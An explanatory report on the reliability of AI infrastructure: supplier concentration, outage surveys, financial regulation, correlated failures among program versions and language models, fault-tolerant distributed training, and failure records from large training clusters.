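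### Why a count of providers misleads

If ten AI services each have a tenth of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is 1,000, which looks healthy. But if eight of them rent their chips from the same cloud and the other two each use a different one, the index measured by cloud is 6,600, about the same as in a market with one and a half equal-sized suppliers. Both figures are correct, but only the second helps predict the effects of a failure at the shared cloud.

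The map shows many such overlaps. According to the documents that Cen and colleagues collected, Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its own users, IBM rents them when a client needs a larger model, and OpenAI also serves its models through Google's cloud. A company that bought one AI service from Microsoft and another from IBM as a precaution could therefore depend on OpenAI for both. Meta, which competes with Google in AI, has a $10 billion contract to use Google's cloud. Some of these companies also invest in one another, so a financial shock could reach several at once.

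Two developers with separate data centres may still use the same company's edge servers, and a fault in those servers would cut users off from both developers' services.

Dependence on shared software is even harder to see from outside. In July 2025 Nvidia announced a fix for a critical flaw in its Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use its accelerators. Many competing cloud providers run this software. Companies announce partnerships but seldom list the components their services run on, so neither market shares nor a map built from news reports would reveal that one flaw could affect many providers.

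### What data centre operators report

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and advises data centres, publishes the best-known statistics on outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that half of the operators in its 2025 survey had suffered an outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. Of the operators with an outage, nearly three quarters rated their worst one as negligible or minimal. Another 10%, or about one in twenty of all operators surveyed, rated it as serious or severe, which means at least some financial loss along with consequences such as breaches of regulations.

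Among operators who had a major outage, 57% said their most recent one cost more than $100,000, and one in five said it cost more than $1 million.

Power equipment inside the data centre is the leading cause of serious outages. The parts that usually fail are the batteries that bridge a power cut, the switches that transfer the load, and the generators. A well-designed site should survive a failure of the public grid, but it must then rely on this equipment, which sometimes does not work. Donnellan and colleagues regard human error as a contributing factor in nine out of ten outages. The most common error is staff failing to follow established procedures, according to an Uptime Institute press release (2026).

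Failures of batteries and switches are mostly local, so spreading work over several sites should protect well against them. But Donnellan and colleagues also report that outages increasingly arise from interactions between software, networks and outside suppliers. In publicly reported cases, fibre and connectivity failures are becoming more common and tend to last longer. Extra sites help less against these failures because, as in the beta-factor model, one failure can affect several sites at once. The analysts add that running active workloads in several places increases cost and complexity, and can introduce unnoticed software weaknesses.

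The evidence on whether cloud services are more reliable than privately run sites is thin. Most respondents told Uptime that the cloud was resilient enough for only some of their workloads, but they often run data centres themselves, and they were giving an opinion, not comparing failure rates. Their employers are nonetheless relying more on third parties. Dubie (2026) reports that cloud, hosting and other third-party facilities held 46% of companies' computing work in 2026, against 44% in data centres the companies own. This was the first time third parties had led in Uptime's surveys. Cost and convenience could explain the shift as easily as reliability.

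A fair comparison would need the hours of service lost per unit of computing work. A survey that only asks whether an organisation has had an outage doesn't measure this, and it makes large operators look less reliable. If every site had a 10% chance of an outage over three years, a company with one site would have a 10% chance of answering yes and a company with twenty sites an 88% chance, even though their sites were equally reliable.

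Survey results also depend on who responds. Uptime Institute's *2026 Resiliency Survey* (2026) had 1,035 respondents, more than 500 of whom were vendors or consultants rather than data centre operators. In the institute's larger annual survey (Uptime Institute, 2026), nearly a quarter of respondents work for service providers, 52% are in North America and Europe, and respondents may skip any question. An engineer responsible for a building may not know that the software inside it failed, and a manager may not count a severe slowdown as an outage. The few companies that own most AI compute barely affect the percentages, because each response counts equally whether the respondent runs one server room or a hundred data centres.

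Donnellan and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, rating the accuracy of surveys as fair to good and of public reports as poor. They prefer the detailed incident records that operators share with Uptime in confidence, but outsiders cannot check those records.

Very little of this evidence concerns AI specifically. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), 11% of respondents said an outage had affected their AI training or inference, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them ran AI at all. Donnellan and colleagues largely exclude large AI data centres from their analysis because most opened only recently and their designs vary widely. Some builders of training sites copied the cheap, less resilient designs of cryptocurrency mines, though more recent sites seem to be better protected.

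Because of shortages, some owners could not get generators or switchgear from their usual manufacturers, so they bought second-hand equipment or turned to suppliers with no record in data centres. The analysts believe this contributed to several failures. More varied equipment is therefore not automatically safer, at least when buyers accept it out of necessity and have had no time to test it. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) still lists supply limits among operators' main difficulties, along with falling grid reliability and staff shortages.

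### What financial regulators found and require

Financial regulators have gone further than most public bodies in mapping these dependencies, because they can require banks to identify their suppliers and because one supplier's failure could disrupt many banks at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) traces how their attention has turned to AI. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that about three quarters of British financial firms used AI, and that large general-purpose models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses.

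In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, concluded that reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure could become such a threat. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities internationally, reached similar conclusions. Both bodies were judging what could happen given how the market is organised, and neither reported a financial crisis caused by an AI supplier.

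British rules already require financial firms to identify their important services and set a limit on tolerable disruption to each. Firms must then work out what each service depends on and show that it would stay within its limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

A separate British regime covers suppliers that many firms share. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten financial stability or confidence in the system. Regulators then supervise that supplier. They published their rules for these suppliers in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby still described the designation of major AI and cloud companies as something commentators expected.

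The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their systems and keep track of their suppliers. It also gives European authorities oversight of critical technology suppliers. The Act covers AI systems that support financial services.

Shelby mainly criticises regulators and firms for usually measuring disruption by how long a service is unavailable. A model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, perhaps because the supplier has changed it or because the firm's customers have changed. A bank could approve the wrong loans for months while every availability measure showed normal service. Outage surveys would also miss this, so their figures understate how often AI services fail their users.

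### Testing whether a supplier can be replaced

Shelby proposes that firms sort their AI dependencies by how they would cope with losing each one. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier within acceptable time and effort. It is degradable if the firm could fall back on something simpler, such as manual work or fixed rules. If neither is possible, the dependency is irreducible, and losing the AI stops the service.

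A bank whose chatbot answers customers' questions has a degradable dependency as long as its call centre can take the load. If the bank then dismisses most of the call centre's staff, the dependency can become irreducible even though the chatbot has not changed. Shelby therefore argues that a written fallback plan without staff, skills and regular practice should not count as protection. A bank that replaces its rule-based payment checks with a model and then scraps the rules can also make its dependency irreducible.

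The test can miss shared dependencies when many firms apply it separately. Suppose 100 banks use one AI supplier, and each passes the test by naming the same rival as its backup. If the rival already serves 100 similar banks and keeps a tenth of its capacity free, it could take on only about eleven more. If both suppliers rent from the same cloud and that cloud fails, the rival could take on none. Shelby acknowledges that no single firm can see such overlaps, and only an authority with information from the whole sector could test for them.

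### Proposals for wider rules and the objection from cost

SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, to give the AI sector the same critical infrastructure status as power and water, with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA leading its protection. ARI (2026) argues that the sector meets CISA's own criteria, including that disruption would do debilitating damage and that existing rules do not adequately manage risks across the sector. Designation would bring federal resources, but Commerce and Treasury already have a large role in AI policy, and choosing a lead agency could be slow.

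*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper published on 3 December, is about the growing use of AI to run critical infrastructure. Power grids, transport and communications increasingly rely on AI, which itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. Mutual dependence of this kind made the networks in Buldyrev and colleagues' model collapse suddenly. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when AI fails.

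They propose that governments and companies start now to apply established methods for managing the risks of new technology to AI in critical infrastructure. They argue that changing course could be prohibitively expensive once utilities have built their operations around AI, whereas the current wave of investment can cover the cost of extra safeguards. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

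Not every safeguard is worth its price, even if adopted early, and a rule forcing operators to diversify their suppliers would be among the more expensive. An operator that had to reserve enough capacity with a second supplier to carry its whole load could end up paying for twice the computing it uses. While chips are scarce, the reservation would also keep others from using them.

Diversifying the upstream layers poses a different problem, because new suppliers may not survive competition with the incumbent. Akimitsu notes that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material appeared. He suggests guaranteed purchases or minimum prices to keep alternative suppliers in business, but taxpayers or buyers would then pay more for as long as the cheaper source remained available.

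Shelby recommends a much cheaper preparation than full duplication, which is to place a common interface between a firm's software and the models it uses so that engineers can change supplier without rewriting everything. This makes switching possible but doesn't reserve capacity with the new supplier. Full duplication is easiest to justify for services such as water treatment, where an interruption could endanger lives and staff can no longer do the work by hand. Duplicating an AI office assistant that people could manage without for a day would cost more than the outages it prevented.

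## Controlled experiments on redundancy and diversity

Researchers can check whether different versions of a system fail independently by giving them all the same test and counting how often they fail together. They have done this with computer programs and language models, and have also tested how well training runs tolerate broken chips.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, aims to avoid the bugs that identical copies of a program share. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together on one input in a million.

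Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a small anti-missile program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out a shared mistake. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

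Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. To see whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability of a joint failure on any one input if failures were independent:

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

Here P₀ is the probability that no program fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, both calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. The formula predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, a tenth of the number observed. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a credible explanation. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

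About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Students at different universities made the same mistakes.

Programs written by programmers who never communicate can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions of a program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together on 0.0025% of them. The actual rate is 0.25%, a hundred times as high, because all the failures fall on the same 1% of inputs.

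Diversity still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for voting groups of three, an improvement of about 18 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) rejected the finding. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that such a small problem left little room for diversity. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

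Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and programs with different faults can fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification fixed so much of the design that the six programs were bound to be similar.

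Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. One of their critics took part in it. They report that its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, and that voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

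The assumption that versions fail independently was therefore wrong in both experiments that tested it. It is less clear whether stricter development methods would make joint failures rarer, because nobody had compared methods in a controlled experiment when Knight and Leveson replied to their critics. Lyu, one of those critics, still called the correlation of faults debatable years later in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk.

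The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. A cloud provider's control software is far larger, and many of its faults are in the connections between components, which this experiment did not test.

### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

AI coding agents make extra versions of a program easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

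Over half of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. That excess is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students' programs, yet voting helped less. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average and voting groups of three on 131, a threefold improvement. More than half of that 387 average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two good programs can easily outvote it.

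Voting could not remove a mistake that many of the programs shared. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes enclose them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' agents. Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs written by different agents. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. A company that had three AI systems each write a control plane might therefore end up with the same bug in all three.

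### Whether language models make the same mistakes

An AI service can also fail by giving a wrong answer, and a second model helps only if it gets that question right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, run by Stanford, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

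Two models' mistakes matched more often if the models came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Their mistakes also matched more often the more accurate the models were, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. A customer who picks the two best models on the market is therefore likely to get a pair with unusually similar weaknesses.

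Random guessing may be too low a baseline, since some wrong answers tempt everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same data, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer option. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. The excess agreement vanished when they analysed OpenAI's models alone and returned as they added other companies' models.

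This disagreement affects the remedy more than the size of the problem. If both of a customer's models fail on a question, the customer gets no right answer, whatever the reason. A more carefully chosen second model might avoid failures caused by similar training, but it would be less likely to help with questions that are simply hard.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often language models all fail on the same problem. It tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 mathematics problems, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. About a third of the best model's errors were therefore on problems that every other model also got wrong. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five (7.9%), a count so small that the true rate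 could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, but when the models had to answer such questions in their own words, they all failed the same 12.7%. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will probably pick the right one. Leaderboards built on multiple-choice questions may therefore make a group of models look safer than it would be in ordinary use.

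Testing models in pairs also underestimates the risk that they all fail together. Chen calculated from the pairwise correlations that all 67 models should fail together on about 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate. These joint failures resemble the shared term in the beta-factor model, which stays the same however many copies an operator adds.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

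$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. For nine models used as judges, φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, no number of extra judges could raise this above 2.6.

Choosing models for their differences reduces errors a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by testing how well a file-compression program could shrink their answers together. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

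### Using a second model as a backup

The value of a backup model depends on how the main model fails. If the main model's provider goes down, the backup only has to be running somewhere the fault has not reached. It then matters whether the two models share a cloud or chip design, but hardly matters whether they make similar mistakes. If the main model stays up but gives wrong answers, someone must notice the errors before switching to the backup, which will repeat many of them.

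Running both models all the time and combining their answers is usually a poor use of money. Chen found that majority votes among three models scored on average 2 to 10 percentage points below the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. Software that tried to send each question to the most suitable model gained almost nothing over always using the best one. Mixing models helped when they were about equally good, but only by about 3 points over asking one model repeatedly.

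For most companies, it probably makes sense to use the best model every day and keep a second one on separate infrastructure for outages, when a somewhat worse answer is better than none.

### Disabling components on purpose

A backup may also fail to take over. Operators check for this with fault injection, deliberately disabling a component to see whether the service recovers. Netflix popularised the practice, also known as chaos engineering, with a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. Engineers typically pick a measure of normal service, such as successful requests per second, and predict that it will hold steady. They introduce a fault that affects a small share of users, and stop the test if the measure drops.

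Google DeepMind applied the idea to AI training in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated random chip failures, assuming that each chip runs for a year on average between failures. When a simulated chip failed, they removed the whole block of chips around it until the chip was repaired. They trained real models on roughly a thousand chips and reduced the data in each training step to imitate the loss of chips from a much larger cluster.

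In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, one failed about every 26 seconds. An ordinary training run, which stops for each failure, spent 27% of its chip time on useful work. A run that could continue with fewer chips raised this to 58%, but it still lost time pausing and reorganising after every failure.

Nobody tests a whole cloud provider by switching it off. Engineers can safely switch off a few servers because the remaining machines take over their work and help to restore them. If they switched off everything, customers would lose service and rivals would not have enough spare chips to serve them. The engineers also could not be sure of ending the test, because the provider might not be able to restart. They can rehearse on one site or on an isolated copy, but a copy does not have millions of customers trying to reconnect at once.

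### Training across separate groups of chips

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so a fault in one place stops the rest. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers developed, lets groups of chips work alone for longer:

1. Each group receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each group trains its copy for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
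3. Each group reports how far its weights have moved since the last exchange.
4. A central program averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to every group.

Suppose one weight starts at 5.0, and after 100 steps it is 4.6 in one group and 4.8 in another. It has fallen by 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.3, so simple averaging sets the shared weight to 4.7. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries forward part of the movement from previous rounds and gives better models than simple averaging. The groups exchange data once every 100 steps instead of after every step, so total traffic falls a hundredfold and slower links between distant sites become usable.

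The original DiLoCo waits for every group at each exchange, but the decoupled version does not. It splits the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step while training continues. The central program merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that breaks down can rejoin later by copying the current state from another group.

The table shows the share of chip time that did useful work in Douillard and colleagues' simulations.

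| Simulated chips | Ordinary training, stops at each failure | Ordinary training, can continue with fewer chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Eight groups of 150,000 chips do about as well as a single cluster of 150,000, because a failure interrupts only the group where it happens. At 1.2 million chips, the decoupled run would finish the same work in about two-thirds of the time the better ordinary run needs.

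The failures had little effect on quality. After training on a trillion tokens with failures at the 1.2-million-chip rate, a model with 5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 69.7 for ordinary training, and 58.6 against 59.4 on image tests. But when the researchers mixed fast and slow chips and the central program never waited for the slower groups, the image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short wait while the program would have been idle anyway brought the score back to 37.0.

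The largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, so any claim about how the method behaves at the size of the leading models is an extrapolation. The experiments also simulated the kind of failure this design handles best. Failures hit chips at random and never hit the central program, which could send a bad update to all eight groups. Training of this kind can be spread over many places and still be managed hierarchically.

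Others have trained models on machines with many different owners. Prime Intellect, a company that specialises in this, reported in 2024 that it had used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 servers across three continents, with 83% to 96% of compute in use.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe their company's method, in which each machine trains only one part of the model and so needs much less memory. In their simulation of unreliable internet links, quality almost matched that of fully synchronised training when 86% of the updates arrived in time, but the run took nearly five times as long. Quality fell sharply once fewer than about 60% arrived in time. The models were tiny, so the result is better evidence of the trade-off between waiting and quality than of what scattered machines could do at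 the frontier.

### Why tests cannot measure rare, shared failures

To be 95% confident that a system has less than a 1% chance of failing each year, an experimenter would need to watch it for about 300 years without a failure. In aviation, the usual target for the most critical systems is at most one failure in a billion hours, and confirming that with the same confidence would take about 340,000 years of failure-free testing.

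Engineers have hoped to avoid such long experiments by testing the versions separately and multiplying their failure rates. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, multiplication gives a joint failure once in 100 million hours, without anyone having to observe that rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reject this shortcut because it assumes that the versions fail independently. An experiment to confirm independence at such low failure rates would take as long as the one the engineers were trying to avoid.

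Pooling the records of several cloud providers does not solve the problem either. Ten providers would accumulate 300 years of operation in 30 years, but those years can be added together only if the providers share no causes of failure and none of them changes its system. Large providers buy many of the same chips and change their software constantly.

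## Failure records from training clusters and AI services

Companies log what breaks in clusters of thousands of chips over weeks or months, so their records cover far more machine time than any experiment. These records show how often parts fail and how quickly operators recover, but include very few failures of a whole site.

### How often training runs stop

The chips in an ordinary training run combine their results at every step, so when one fails, the others wait until a timer runs out and the software ends the run. The usual communication software also fixes its list of participants at the start, so the remaining chips cannot continue without the failed one. Operators have to replace it, reconnect every machine and reload the last checkpoint.

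If chips fail independently and at a steady rate, the mean time between failures for the whole run is the mean for one chip divided by the number of chips:

$$M_{\text{run}} = \frac{M_{\text{chip}}}{N}$$

Doubling the number of chips therefore halves the time between failures.

The best-known record comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models that it trained on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days of training, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and 47 planned ones. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and interruptions required significant manual work only three times.

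Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. The report gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. The counts for all the causes add up to exactly 419, so the mistake is probably in the percentage. Going by the counts, the yearly rate of chip and memory failures is

$$\frac{148 + 72}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 9.1\%$$

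The share of chips that break for good is probably lower, because some work again after a reset and one bad chip can interrupt a run several times. All 419 interruptions together amount to about 17 per 100 chips a year.

Later records cover larger runs and newer hardware. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with about 32,000 and about 100,000 chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on two runs on 9,600 chips by ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster in South Korea. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the newest data, from Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system, which links the 72 chips in a rack so closely that they can work almost as one machine.

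| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Interruptions per 100 chips a year | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 17 | over 90% |
| Meta, later run | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 10 | 95–97% |
| Meta, largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 29 | 44% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | 14 hours | 7 | up to 97% |
| Lablup | 504 | 78 hours | 22 | not given |
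| Reflection AI | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 30 | 77% |

The rates are calculated from the published counts, assuming eight chips per server for Meta's 32,000-chip run. They are only roughly comparable because, for example, Lablup counts some cases of poor performance as failures, and Reflection AI's 77% includes 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else.

Even allowing for this, the rate per chip varies about fourfold, and the type of chip explains only part of it. ByteDance's first run had 155 failures in three months. Its second, on the same kind of cluster, had 94 in one month and trained a newer type of model that needed more custom software. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators withheld a server from a job. Reflection AI found that how often its runs were interrupted depended more on the cluster than on its training software.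 Its high rate may partly reflect one new installation, so it is weak evidence that rack-scale systems are less reliable in general.

The inverse rule also seems too optimistic at the largest scale. At the failure rate in Meta's run of 32,000 chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes. A cluster of that size spans several buildings and needs extra network equipment to connect them, which may account for some of the difference.

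Google DeepMind's simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo assumed a failure rate much higher than any of these, with each chip failing once a year on average. That is more than three times Reflection AI's rate, so the simulated cluster of 600,000 chips failed about as often as a cluster of two million would at Reflection AI's rate.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint protects earlier work but can hold up training. Suppose each save takes s minutes, the run saves every T minutes, and failures come every M minutes on average. Saving takes up about s/T of the time. A failure comes halfway between two saves on average, so it destroys T/2 minutes of work. The share of time lost is therefore about

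$$\text{loss} = \frac{s}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

Saving more often increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{2sM} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{loss} = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{M}}$$

If each save takes one minute and a failure occurs every three hours, roughly Llama 3's rate, the best interval between saves is 19 minutes and the run loses about 10.5% of its time. If a failure occurs every 45 minutes, the best interval is 9.5 minutes and the loss doubles to 21%. Using four times as many chips therefore doubles the loss if the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of chips.

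These figures exclude restart time. A ten-minute restart would add nearly 6 percentage points to the loss in the first case and 22 in the second. Since Meta lost less than 10% in total during the Llama 3 run, each save must have delayed training by much less than a minute.

Newer systems save checkpoints with hardly any pause in training. They copy the state of the run into each server's ordinary memory while the chips keep training, and write it to storage afterwards. In a test on 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every training step and slowed the run by less than 1%. When a run saves this often, a failure destroys very little work, and most of the remaining lost time comes from finding the fault and restarting.

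### Shortening restarts and avoiding them

Reflection AI recorded 103 restarts of its training run over 20 days of training. The median time before the first new training step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the failure, shutting down and assigning machines took 5.5 minutes of this, and starting the training software took 4.2. The run then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of full speed. Overall, a typical restart disrupted training for about an hour, and 19 times the run crashed again before it had recovered its speed.

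The 77% in the table does not account for this slow running. At full speed the run used 21% of the chips' theoretical peak, but the average over all its steps was 18%. With both losses combined, the run did roughly two-thirds of the work it could have done without interruptions.

Much of this loss was avoidable. For the last fifth of the run, Reflection AI introduced fixes including better detection of faulty hardware and a different checkpoint frequency, and the share of time spent on useful training rose from 73% to 92%. CoreWeave's *What Comes Next* advertises up to 98% on the company's cloud, but this is a vendor's best figure and therefore weaker evidence than the record of a complete run.

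Spare machines also shorten restarts. Salpekar and colleagues found that getting replacements from Meta's general pool could take up to five minutes, and that having machines already on standby cut most of this delay. Reflection AI uses 16 of the 18 servers in each rack for its main job. It keeps the other two as spares, which run less important work until the main job needs them.

ByteDance keeps four standby machines for a job on 1,024 machines. Wan and colleagues chose this number by assuming that machines fail independently, and it should be enough on 99% of days. They also consider a network switch failure, which could take out 32 machines at once and leave the job waiting for 28 more.

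Replacing every machine that might be faulty can be faster than finding the exact fault. When a run hangs without an error message, ByteDance's software compares what each machine was doing and removes the whole group that looks abnormal, which might be eight machines with only one or two faulty. Wan and colleagues accept losing the healthy machines because nearly 10,000 chips would otherwise sit idle while engineers investigate. They also hold back less urgent changes to the training code until the next failure, so that they only have to restart once.

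At the largest scale, faster restarts are not enough, because larger clusters fail more often and also take longer to restart. Connecting all the chips takes 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size takes up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, which gives the 44% in the table.

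Meta's method keeps training going with fewer chips after a failure. It divides the cluster into several replicas, each a complete copy of the model spread over thousands of chips. When a chip fails, only its replica stops, and that replica rejoins later, much as a group does in Decoupled DiLoCo. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this reduces the delay from ten minutes to three and raises useful training time to 80%. Unlike DiLoCo's groups, the replicas still combine their results at every step, so they need fast links. The researchers found no significant harm to the model's quality, though they tested this on 256 chips and extrapolated to the full size.

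### Faults that produce no error message

Spare machines help only when operators know which machine has failed. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. Because the chips combine their results during training, the wrong number affects every copy of the model. The copies still match, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The next checkpoint also saves the damage, and engineers may have to go back to an earlier one.

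Running the same calculation on two chips and comparing the results would expose the error, but it would double the computation. In ordinary training each replica works on different data, so there is no second result to compare.

Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption. In the later run on 32,000 chips, corruption and other numerical faults accounted for 37 of 678. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped to values above ten million. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed, so the true number of cases could be higher.

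Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of the faulty machines. When ordinary tests find nothing, they rerun a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines. In their example, 24 machines numbered 0 to 23 form six groups of four, and the fault reappears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The engineers then regroup the machines, and the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 was in both groups, so it must be the faulty one. The method needs two rounds of tests, but it gives a clear answer only if a single machine is at fault and the error happens again.

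This kind of fault takes far longer to resolve than a crash. At ByteDance, invalid numerical results took an average of 71 minutes to resolve, compared with about a minute and a half for the most common type of chip error.

Crash counts leave out the time lost when some chips keep working correctly but slow down, which makes the whole run wait for them. In a study that Lablup cites, slow machines affected 59% of training jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed those jobs by 35% on average. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion.

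### Faults larger than one machine

Most of the recorded failures affected one machine, but a few affected more. Salpekar and colleagues blame a growing number of storage failures on a single bug in the drives' built-in software that stopped the drives from accepting new data. Meta's automated systems handled this common-cause failure by removing the affected servers. At Reflection AI, one fault took down several racks, and several power problems made the company's entire fleet unusable.

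These cases are too few to estimate how often a whole site is lost. The runs with a stated length, at Meta, ByteDance, Lablup and Reflection AI, total only about nine months of operation, whereas confirming a yearly risk below 1% would take about 300 years of operation. Companies are also more likely to publish records of runs they finished.

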